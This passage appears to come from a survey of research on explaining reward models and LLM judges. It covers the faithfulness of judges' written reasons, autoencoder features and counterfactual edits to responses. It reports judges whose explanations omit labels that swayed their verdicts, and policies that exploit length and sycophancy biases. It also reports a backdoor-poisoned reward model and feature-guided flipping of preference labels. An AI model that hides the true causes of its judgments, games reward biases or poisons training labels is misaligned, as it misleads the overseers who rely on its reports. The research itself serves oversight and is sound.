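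Better reasons came with better verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on two difficult benchmarks:

| Training reward | RM-Bench, 14B | JudgeBench, 14B | RM-Bench, 30B | JudgeBench, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

They then used both versions of the larger model as reward models in RLHF. The policy trained with the combined version scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the other policy and 41.1% before RLHF. On a set of hard prompts, the two policies' scores were closer, at 21.2% and 19.1%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

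Human explanations are expensive, so *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trains a second model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. This model then supplies rewards for preference pairs that have no human explanation. In RLHF, the resulting policy won 52% and lost 39% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model had learned from verdicts alone. *R-Align* gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model judges that the reasoning agrees with a reference explanation.

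In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object that a sound argument can differ from the reference explanation and a poor one can resemble it. Their method, DeCert, needs no reference. It scores a written judgment on whether its claims are valid, cover the important differences between the responses, and are enough to support the verdict.

The last of these scores counts every criterion the judgment leaves out against the preferred response. For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a judgment prefers response A but establishes only that A is more correct. If B were better on everything else, A's margin would be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, so the stated reason doesn't guarantee that A wins. If the judgment also establishes that A follows the instructions better, A wins by at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

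DeCert trains the model to prefer the judgment with the best argument when several reach the same correct verdict. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 76.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 when trained on verdicts from the same data. DeCert also reduced the share of reasons that were non sequiturs, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, from 21.5% to 3.3%.

However, language models assess the arguments, and they may do this poorly without human reasons for comparison. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed a critique directly and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, was right only 27% of the time without the human critique.

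None of these rewards distinguishes a judge whose reasons led to its verdict from one that reached the verdict some other way and then wrote the same reasons. The higher accuracy is some evidence that the reasons matter, since Wang and colleagues rewarded the verdict in both training runs but the reasons in only one. But training changes the whole network, so it could have improved the verdicts without making them depend on the written text.

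Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, and the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them. A model can therefore write good reasons and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

### Irrelevant labels and unmentioned influences

To test whether a judge's reasons omit something that affected its verdict, researchers can add an irrelevant label to a response. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled each response with a claim about who wrote it or when, then swapped the labels.

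GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42% when the dates were reversed. The labels must therefore have changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped. The explanations from both models cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and none mentioned a label.

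These explanations were certainly incomplete, but the required format put the verdict before the reason, and a language model can't base a verdict on text it has yet to write. The experiment therefore shows only that justifications written after a verdict can hide its causes. A generative reward model that reasons before giving its verdict might do better.

Judges' explanations do sometimes mention what influenced their verdicts. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that when newer judges preferred answers with citations, their explanations consistently described those answers as better supported or easier to verify. This may be because citations, unlike date labels, are a respectable reason for preferring an answer. The paper doesn't treat these explanations as proof that citations caused the preference, because explanations also mentioned citations when the judges declared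 a tie.

An omission doesn't prove that the rest of an explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt. For example, a label might make a judge look harder for flaws in the older answer, and those flaws might decide the verdict. An explanation that cited only the flaws would be accurate, but an overseer wouldn't learn about the label from it.

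### Writing the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether judges resist irrelevant information better if they have to record their evidence before scoring. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which compared summaries of documents. In most experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so labels that attributed one of them to an older kind of program were irrelevant.

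In the evidence-first method, the judge wrote notes with quotations on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. Tapwal and colleagues compared this method with asking the judge for a verdict and a brief explanation, and with asking it to consider the same four criteria without fixed notes.

| | Verdict and explanation | Four criteria | Evidence first |
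|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the researchers corrected false labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary after padding it with redundant text, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |

Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, but fixed notes nearly eliminated the effect. Part of the improvement comes from ties, which the evidence-first judges declared in 82% to 94% of cases without labels. Judges that gave a verdict and an explanation almost never declared one. A tie is sensible when the two responses are paraphrases, but these results don't show how the method would perform when one response is clearly better.

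The results also don't show that the notes determined the scores. The published prompt tells the judge to use only the notes, but it also includes the summaries and their labels, so the judge could have used the summaries directly. Tapwal and colleagues consider resistance to irrelevant labels necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Removing or changing the reasons

If a reward model is just as accurate without writing out its reasons, those reasons may have little effect on its verdict. *Omni-Reward* (2025) compared generative reward models with and without a written critique before the verdict. The critique helped weaker models, but made little difference to stronger ones and sometimes slightly reduced their accuracy.

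This comparison may understate the effect, because models can reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of 36 models, written reasoning added 2.7 points over its answers when asked to respond directly, but 16.0 points over its answers when forced to do so. A strong judge could show little benefit from a critique for the same reason, though the researchers weren't studying judges.

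Users can no longer switch off reasoning in flagship models, as Ariel and colleagues note. This also complicates the evidence about order. A reasoning model may reach a verdict in its private reasoning before it writes its list of reasons, even though the list appears before the final verdict.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges did better on static tests, but policies trained against the direct judges mostly scored higher under a separate "gold" reward model. In mathematics, however, Rahman and colleagues found that a verifier that wrote out its reasons produced better policies. The 2026 study trained its two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not have caused the difference it found.

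Even a clean removal test mixes two effects. *CRoS* (2026), a study of general reasoning models, points out that cutting out reasoning also removes information. If the judge's notes contain a character count, deleting them may change the verdict because the judge no longer has the count.

A more direct test would change a reason and leave the responses alone. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states the principle that if someone alters the justification, the final prediction should change accordingly. For the advertisements, researchers could replace "A exceeds the limit" with "A is within the limit" and have the judge continue from there. If the verdict changed, they would know that this sentence can affect it.

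If the verdict stayed the same, the judge might have ignored its written reasons, or it might have checked the advertisements again and rejected the false statement, as we would want. *CRoS* reports a related problem with rewarding models for changing their answers after researchers insert mistakes into their reasoning. The models explored less and corrected themselves less often.

Sun and colleagues instead edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point no longer held, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed to match. DeCert raised the share of reasons that changed correctly from 64.5% to 88.9% for a Llama model, and from 87.2% to 93.4% for a Qwen model. The reasons therefore depend on what the responses contain. But the judge could still base its verdict on the responses without using those reasons, and Sun and colleagues say that their tests do not establish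 faithfulness.

A reason can even reflect information that the model has but doesn't use. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) covers 50 judges on comparisons in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations agreed 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. Much of the information needed for a better verdict was therefore present in these models but didn't determine their verdicts. A written reason could draw on that information and be correct, even though something else decided the verdict.

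## Features inside the reward model

A scalar reward model outputs a score without an explanation, but researchers can trace how it computed the score when its weights are public. They can break the computation down by network component, or by learned features that may correspond more closely to human concepts.

### Splitting a score among components

A transformer, the type of network used for these models, keeps a running total of activations for each token. The total starts as a list of numbers that represents the token itself. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which collects information from earlier tokens, and of an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. At the last token of a response, the total is

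h = e + Σ_ℓ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

where e is the starting list, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in layer ℓ. The final layer takes a weighted sum of h, so we can multiply each part by w separately and add the results:

w · h + b = w · e + Σ_ℓ (w · a_ℓ + w · m_ℓ) + b

This is component attribution. To explain a preference pair, researchers subtract the rejected response's terms from the preferred response's, and b cancels.

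Most models divide h by its overall size before applying w. Dividing every term by the same number keeps the split exact for a single response. But that number depends on all the parts, so if one part grew, the other terms would shrink. Nadaf's library, reward-lens, leaves out this division when it computes the terms.

Each term measures only what a component adds directly to the score, not what it contributes through later layers. Suppose one of two responses contains a false claim. An early layer detects the claim and adds a signal to the running total at right angles to w, so the signal has no direct effect on the score. A late layer uses the signal and adds −2 along w. Attribution then assigns the whole gap of 2 between the responses to the late layer and none of it to the early layer, even though the early layer detected the false claim.

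Activation patching would also give the early layer credit. Researchers run the model on the accurate response but replace one component's activation with the one from the other response. The later layers then recompute their outputs, and the researchers record how far the score falls:

| Component | Attribution: share of the gap | Patching: fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0 | 2 |
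| Late layer | 2 | 2 |

Patching effects need not add up to the gap, and here their sum is twice the gap. They can also be too small. If a backup layer applied the penalty whenever the late layer failed to, moving the late layer's activation from the accurate response into the false one would not change the score.

### Do the two methods agree?

Nadaf applied both methods to two 32-layer reward models, ArmoRM and an earlier Skywork model with a conventional single output. In the attribution results, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest terms for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories (helpfulness, correctness and safety).

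Patching pointed elsewhere. For one helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the largest terms came from the MLPs in the last three layers, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects came from the first two layers, at 30.31 and 11.53 for their MLPs and 6.09 for the first attention block. For a correctness pair, attention blocks nearer the middle had the largest effects. The weak average correlations mentioned earlier, between the sizes of the terms and of the patching effects, break down by category as follows:

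| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category, so each of the two averages covers three pairs. Patching all 64 blocks took about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution, which may explain the small sample.

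The patching method may also have created some of the disagreement. Nadaf found that late MLPs had almost no effect when patched and suggested that parallel routes through the network compensated. Nothing can compensate for the last layer's MLP in this way, because only the rescaling and w come after it. Swapping its activation at the last token should change the score by roughly its contribution to the gap. But reward-lens aligns the two responses from the start and swaps activations only up to the length of the shorter one. If the patched response is longer, its last token keeps its original activation, so swapping the last layer's MLP can't change the score.

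The effects of patching early layers may be too large for a related reason. At each position after the prompt, the swap mixes activations from two different texts, which can put the network in a state that no real response would produce. The effect of 30.31 is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between two helpfulness responses. The false-claim example shows that attribution and patching can disagree, but six pairs with a flawed alignment are weak evidence of how often they do.

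### Inside ArmoRM

Nadaf also tracked how the score gap between two responses develops, by multiplying the running total after each layer by w. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network in every category. In ArmoRM, this happened earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

ArmoRM also relied on different components for different categories. The overlap between categories' ten most prominent components was 0.43 to 0.67 for ArmoRM, compared with 0.82 to 1.00 for the Skywork model, whose top ten were nearly the same in every category. Nadaf attributes both differences to ArmoRM's separate criteria.

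However, Nadaf used the plain average of the weight vectors for ArmoRM's 19 criteria. ArmoRM never produces the resulting score, because its gating network weights the criteria according to the prompt. On a prompt where safety gets most of the weight, the components that matter could be quite different.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to concepts such as agreement and verbosity. In the Skywork model, adding more of a concept's direction raised the score linearly. Nadaf treats this as causal evidence, but a linear final layer would produce the same result whatever the directions mean. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the concept's direction and w, as the layer's arithmetic predicts. The labels are also doubtful, since the directions for "confidence" and "hedging" raised the score by similar amounts.

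### Sparse autoencoders

Components are a poor match for human reasons because one MLP does many jobs. Individual entries of h are little better, since networks seem to represent more concepts than they have entries, with each entry taking part in many of them. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these concepts. One common design takes an activation x and computes

z = TopK(W_enc (x − c))

x̂ = W_dec z + c

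The encoder, in the first line, turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, and TopK sets all but the K largest to zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds x by adding up one direction for each active feature, and c is a learned constant. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, so it favours features that rebuild the activation from a few parts, whether or not they correspond to concepts people would recognise.

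If researchers apply an autoencoder to h, the score becomes approximately

Σ_i z_i (w · d_i) + a constant

where d_i is the direction for feature i. A feature with an activation of 2 and a w · d_i of 0.3 would add 0.6 to the score. The sum is only approximate because x̂ differs from x. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, measured the effect of this error using autoencoders trained on a base model, Llama 3.1, and applied to a reward model built from it. In the first ten layers, replacing an activation with its reconstruction moved the score by 0.65 to 1.14. In later layers, where the reward model had diverged further from the base model, the reconstructions became unreliable. A change of 1.1 in the gap between two responses can turn an even choice into a 75% preference, although some of the error may cancel if it affects both responses in the same way.

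### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this error by computing the score from the features themselves. Their model, SARM, gives each feature a weight:

r = Σ_i w_i z_i

They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used activations only from the last token of each sentence, hoping to find features of whole sentences rather than of single words. They then discarded the second half of the network, froze the encoder, and trained the remaining layers and the weights w_i on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The largest version has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which contribute to any one score.

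SARM did slightly better on RewardBench 2 than the Skywork model that Nadaf studied. Much of its advantage came from the questions with several equally good answers:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Equally good answers | Average of the other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 73.6 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SARM, autoencoder trained on every token | 71.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| SARM, randomly initialised encoder | 68.4 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
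| Conventional Skywork model | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

The comparison with a random encoder suggests that pretraining the autoencoder helps. But Zhang and colleagues don't compare SARM with an ordinary final layer on the same half of the network, so we can't tell whether computing the score from features reduces accuracy. Newer scalar models have reached 84.1.

The SARM paper tested whether people could adjust the model by picking the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed.

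Part of this result was guaranteed, because changing w_i changes a score by z_i times that amount, which is zero when the feature is inactive. The new information is that this feature was often active in safe responses. The experiment doesn't show whether the gap between safe and unsafe responses widened, which is what would matter in training. The comparison group mixed unsafe responses with responses to every other kind of prompt, so an increase in the unsafe responses' scores could have been hard to see.

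### What the labels leave out

SARM's score is by design an exact sum of feature contributions, but the interpretation of each feature needs evidence. Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activated a feature and had GPT-4o describe what they had in common. One feature with a positive weight was labeled "ethical considerations". Its published examples include a warning about requests for sensitive information and a suggestion to discuss equality and respect, but also an offer to answer any other questions, which is unrelated to ethics.

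The feature might respond to the polite redirection that often follows a refusal. If so, a policy could raise its score by ending every answer with an offer of further help, and an overseer who trusted the label would think the reward model was encouraging ethical behaviour. The published examples don't show which description is right.

Other labels have similar problems. A feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" is active on a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder doesn't guarantee that its features will match human concepts.

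The features may also have changed during preference training. The encoder stayed fixed, but training changed the layers that supply its input, and the Bradley-Terry loss didn't require those layers to keep using each feature in the same way. GPT-4o's labels are based on the finished model, so they aren't out of date. But the original reason to expect each feature to represent one thing was that it helped rebuild activations from a few parts, and that reason may no longer apply.

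A better test would check whether a label predicts where the feature will be active in new text, as Movva and colleagues did for their features of preference data. Researchers could then edit a response to change the quality the label describes, and see whether the feature's activation and the score change too. The features could also show when an edit has changed more than intended. For example, deleting the last sentence of an answer to shorten it might also remove a polite offer of help.

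### High accuracy with random directions

A reward model's accuracy is weak evidence that its features are meaningful. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. It uses 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones, and measures how strongly each response's activation points along each feature's direction. A small neural network turns these 256 measurements into a score, so the score isn't a sum of separate contributions, as it is in SARM.

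| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than the selected ones. Random heads also did surprisingly well in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. A reward model can therefore be accurate even if nobody could say what its directions represent.

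When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter a policy's own responses for DPO, models using the selected features produced policies that scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than models using the full activation did. The researchers attribute this to the features being more stable when the policy's responses differ from the training data. The differences are small, though, and would not show that the features are labeled correctly.

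### Finding the pairs that teach safety

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, tested a group of features by changing the training data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 102,000 preference pairs about safety, then fitted sparse autoencoders to the models' activations. For each feature, they compared its total activation in preferred responses, h⁺, with its total in rejected ones, h⁻:

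s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how closely the top-ranked features related to safety, and Li and colleagues kept 32 with the highest rating. On a random sample of 100 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

They used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe responses, reversed the labels on 5% of the dataset, and trained a new reward model. For the smaller model, the results on the first RewardBench were:

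| How they chose the pairs to reverse | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the original model's reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Using the features to choose which labels to reverse damaged safety more than using the reward gap did, without harming chat. Reversing 0.5% of the labels with the features lowered the safety score to 83.1. The features therefore identify pairs that matter specifically for safety, which could help developers find mislabelled data or show an attacker which labels to change.

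This is better evidence than a list of plausible examples, but it covers 32 features together and doesn't test the label of any single feature. It also measures how the pairs affect a new reward model, so the original model could represent safety clearly and still base many of its scores on something else. Changing the features inside the original model would be a more direct test, which Li and colleagues left for later work.

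### Features that change when the wording does

A reward model's preference sometimes reverses when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) produced such reversals in three ways. In the first, GPT-4o repeatedly paraphrased the words the score was most sensitive to until the preference flipped. The second added a phrase to the worse response calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better one. The third put a trigger word in the prompt given to a deliberately poisoned model.

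To find the features involved, the paper takes the difference d_j between the activations of feature j in the two responses, ignoring the sign. It calls a feature unstable if

|average of (d_j before the change − d_j after it)| > E

for some threshold E. A classifier could use the features to distinguish altered pairs from the originals much better than it could use the raw activations. For an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and paraphrases of HH-RLHF responses, its accuracy was 94.6% with features and 50.9% without them.

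This doesn't prove the classifier found the cause of the reversals. It compared reversed pairs with untouched ones, so it may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting. Paraphrases that left the preference intact would have been a better comparison.

The attempts to repair the scores suggest the same caution. The researchers suppressed the features that had become unusually active, or trained a small correction that used all the features:

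| Reward model and repair | Paraphrased pairs put right | Original pairs still right | Change on RewardBench 2, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, suppression | 29.5% | 85.8% | −5.6 |
| Llama-based, learned correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-based, suppression | 44.0% | 76.8% | −23.4 |
| Qwen-based, learned correction | 33.3% | 93.5% | 0.0 |

Suppressing the features restored fewer than half of the reversed preferences and damaged many correct ones, so the features either did not cause most of the reversals or also had other effects. The learned correction did much better on added phrases, correcting 81.3% of pairs for the Llama-based model and 95.2% for the Qwen-based one. Suppression corrected only 25.2% and 60.5%. An added phrase is a more uniform change than a paraphrase, so a learned correction may undo it more easily.

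### Removing a preference for formatting

Suppressing features works better when researchers know exactly what to remove. For *SteerRM*, Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and then produce copies with only the formatting removed. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer.

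Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise found that units associated with several biases were mainly in early layers, with one exception. This fits the example of the false claim, in which an early layer detects something that a later layer turns into a lower score. An overseer using component attribution would probably focus on the later layer, even though the formatting is easiest to isolate in a much earlier one.

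### Training a policy on an edited reward

An edited reward model could score higher on a benchmark even if policies trained with it still learn the same bad behavior. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training policies with the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

Their method starts with a sparse autoencoder, but they assign some of its features to named qualities, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). To learn the length feature, for example, the autoencoder uses differences in word count and responses rewritten to be longer or shorter. They then compute C, the covariance between h and the feature, which shows how the activation tends to change as responses get longer. The edit changes only the final layer's weights:

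w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C

When λ = 1, the edited score no longer correlates with the feature on the data used to compute C, but the edit can also change how other features are rewarded. Suppose h has one entry for accuracy and one for length, with w = (1, 1). If length varies independently of accuracy, C is (0, 1) and the edit gives w′ = (1, 0), which removes only the reward for length. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate, C might be (0.5, 1). The edit then gives w′ = (0.4, −0.2), which weakens the reward for accuracy and penalises length. To limit these side effects, Liu and colleagues choose λ so that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by no more than a set amount.

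Combining several edits raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8% across five reward models. On comparisons where style conflicts with people's preferences, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1% for the reward model later used to train two policies, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 judged that the edited reward made the policies' responses less needlessly long and less sycophantic, with similar quality.

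This is the most direct evidence that named features can help control training. The names correctly predicted which habits would decline in a newly trained policy's responses. But Liu and colleagues chose the qualities in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that features can reveal a reason nobody suspected. An autoencoder without assigned features might find one, but its labels would need the kind of testing that SARM's labels have not had.

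The experiment also can't show that length and sycophancy are separate reasons inside the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study by Beigi and colleagues in which responses that exploited either bias had nearly identical internal representations. A policy trained to exploit one bias also showed more of the other. An edit labelled "length" might therefore reduce sycophancy as well, and an overseer might credit the wrong feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, including four recent ones, and still classes it as an unsolved problem.

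## Explanations tested by editing the response

Researchers can test how an attribute of a response affects its reward score by changing only that attribute, scoring the response again, and treating the difference as the attribute's effect. If a polite answer scores 3.0 and a curt version of the same answer scores 2.4, politeness added 0.6 in that case. This test is simpler than studying the features inside a reward model, which requires the model's weights. It needs only scores, so it also works on an LLM judge whose developer keeps the weights private.

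Comparing the average scores of polite and curt responses in an existing dataset would take less work than editing responses, but the two groups may differ in ways besides politeness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which responses with negative sentiment also tend to contain typos. A reward model that ignored sentiment but penalised typos would still give the positive responses a higher average score.

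### Edits that flip a preference

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) edit responses to explain why a reward model prefers one to another. They chose 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in a response and rewrites the text around them, making the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. The reward model then compares the rewrite with the other, unedited response. The rewrite is a counterfactual if it flips the preference. Otherwise it is a semifactual, which shows that the model would have made the same choice even with that change.

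In one example, a student asks for exam advice. Making the preferred answer vague lowers its score but leaves it ahead of the other answer, while making it encourage cheating puts it behind. The method found edits to each response that reversed the preference in 69% of comparisons from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and 80% from the helpfulness half. On HelpSteer2, which has much longer responses, the rate was only 33%. When GPT-4o made 15 random rewrites instead, the rates were 22%, 21% and 4%.

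Jiang and colleagues measure a model's general sensitivity to each attribute by calculating how often changing that attribute flips a preference. They compared three small reward models, only one of which had been trained on the harmlessness data. When GPT-4o worsened the preferred responses in that data, this model was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding an answer. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated only weakly with the other two models' rankings (Kendall's τ of 0.16 and 0.10), which were more similar to each other (0.68), so the method detected a known difference in training.

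Editing the response can also distinguish models that prefer the same response for different reasons. Two of the models preferred a response that withheld private information about the owner of a phone number. One model's preference reversed when the response became less assertive or less appropriate in tone. The other's reversed only after edits to sensitivity and informativeness, which suggests that privacy had more influence on its preference. In another case, a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights scored higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful or factually wrong.

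A flip rate depends on both the size of an edit's effect and how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point flips the preference when the gap is 0.5 but not when it is 2, so a model that scored the original pairs closely may seem sensitive to everything. Jiang and colleagues also point out that semifactuals include edits that moved the score in the unintended direction. The average change in score avoids both problems if the edits changed only the intended attribute.

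### Rewriting twice

Language models often change more than they should. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel and leave everything else alone. GPT-4o corrected the typos as well. In the table, the last version comes from asking GPT-4o to reverse its own edit:

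| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, and the effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

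To see when this works, suppose the score is a sum of two parts,

R = f(w, z) + g(e)

where w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, z is everything the rewriter leaves alone, and e is everything it might change by accident. The rewrite without the attribute scores f(0, z) + g(e₁), and the one with it scores f(1, z) + g(e₂). If the accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions, g(e₁) and g(e₂) are equal on average, and the average difference is f(1, z) − f(0, z), the effect we want. The method therefore assumes that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with anything else. Reber and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the estimate is correct on average and converges to the true effect as the sample grows.

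RATE was tested in cases where the right answer was roughly known. One test measured the effect of beginning a review with a vowel, which should be near zero. As more typos were added to the reviews that began with a vowel, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from single rewrites and unedited reviews became increasingly negative. Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be near zero. As the proportion of long reviews that were positive increased, the estimate from unedited reviews changed a great deal, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and RATE's remained stable.

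For several leading reward models of the time, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger with unedited responses than with RATE. Reber and colleagues conclude that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of the measurement. They also examined a reward model designed to correct the length bias of an earlier model, FsfairX. The improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. These results don't overturn the finding by Singhal and colleagues that RLHF made answers much longer, because Singhal's team studied different reward models and measured what policies learned.

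### When the errors don't cancel

The correction works in some of the published rewrites but not in others. One response, which ArmoRM scored at 0.077, asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. When GPT-4o was told to make the response more positive, it replaced the question with an explanation of the service, and the score rose to 0.108. When GPT-4o made the text negative again, it kept the explanation, and the score fell to 0.094. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.031 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.014 under RATE, which compares the two rewrites.

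Another response listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to do. GPT-4o's negative version listed what the degree is *unable* to do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it back raised the score to 0.109. RATE therefore attributes the 0.070 difference to sentiment, but the negative version also changed the facts and probably stopped answering the question. This side effect occurs in only one direction, so rewriting twice doesn't remove it. Length poses a similar problem, because a rewriter often adds information to lengthen an answer and removes information to shorten it.

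Some edits make little sense. For example, when GPT-4o had to express negative sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, it wrote a question about whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to check for such cases and use only datasets where the attribute clearly applies.

The assumption that side effects simply add to the score can fail too. Suppose politeness adds 1 point to a clean response and nothing to one full of typos. GPT-4o would correct the typos in both rewrites, so RATE would estimate an effect of 1 even if every response in the dataset was full of typos.

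### Comparing the effects with human preferences

An attribute that raises the score may also appeal to people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to measure the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people then judged each of 100 pairs per attribute.

The four reward models tested strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. The study's three LLM judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. An overseer who saw only the scores would probably have suspected the preference for lists first.

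### Explanations that must pass two checks

All of these studies begin with attributes that someone chose. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to read two scored responses and propose its own explanations, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". To check an explanation, another model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes both checks if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

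The explainer first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then proposes several for each of 4,000 pairs, and DPO trains it to prefer those that passed both checks to those that didn't. The results below are for FsfairX and an explainer with 4 billion parameters, on 300 new pairs:

| Source of explanations | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
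| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer, imitation only | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer, after DPO | 65% | 59% | 48% |

On two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%. The comparison somewhat favours the trained explainer, because only it was trained on this kind of test, although a different model made the edits in the evaluation.

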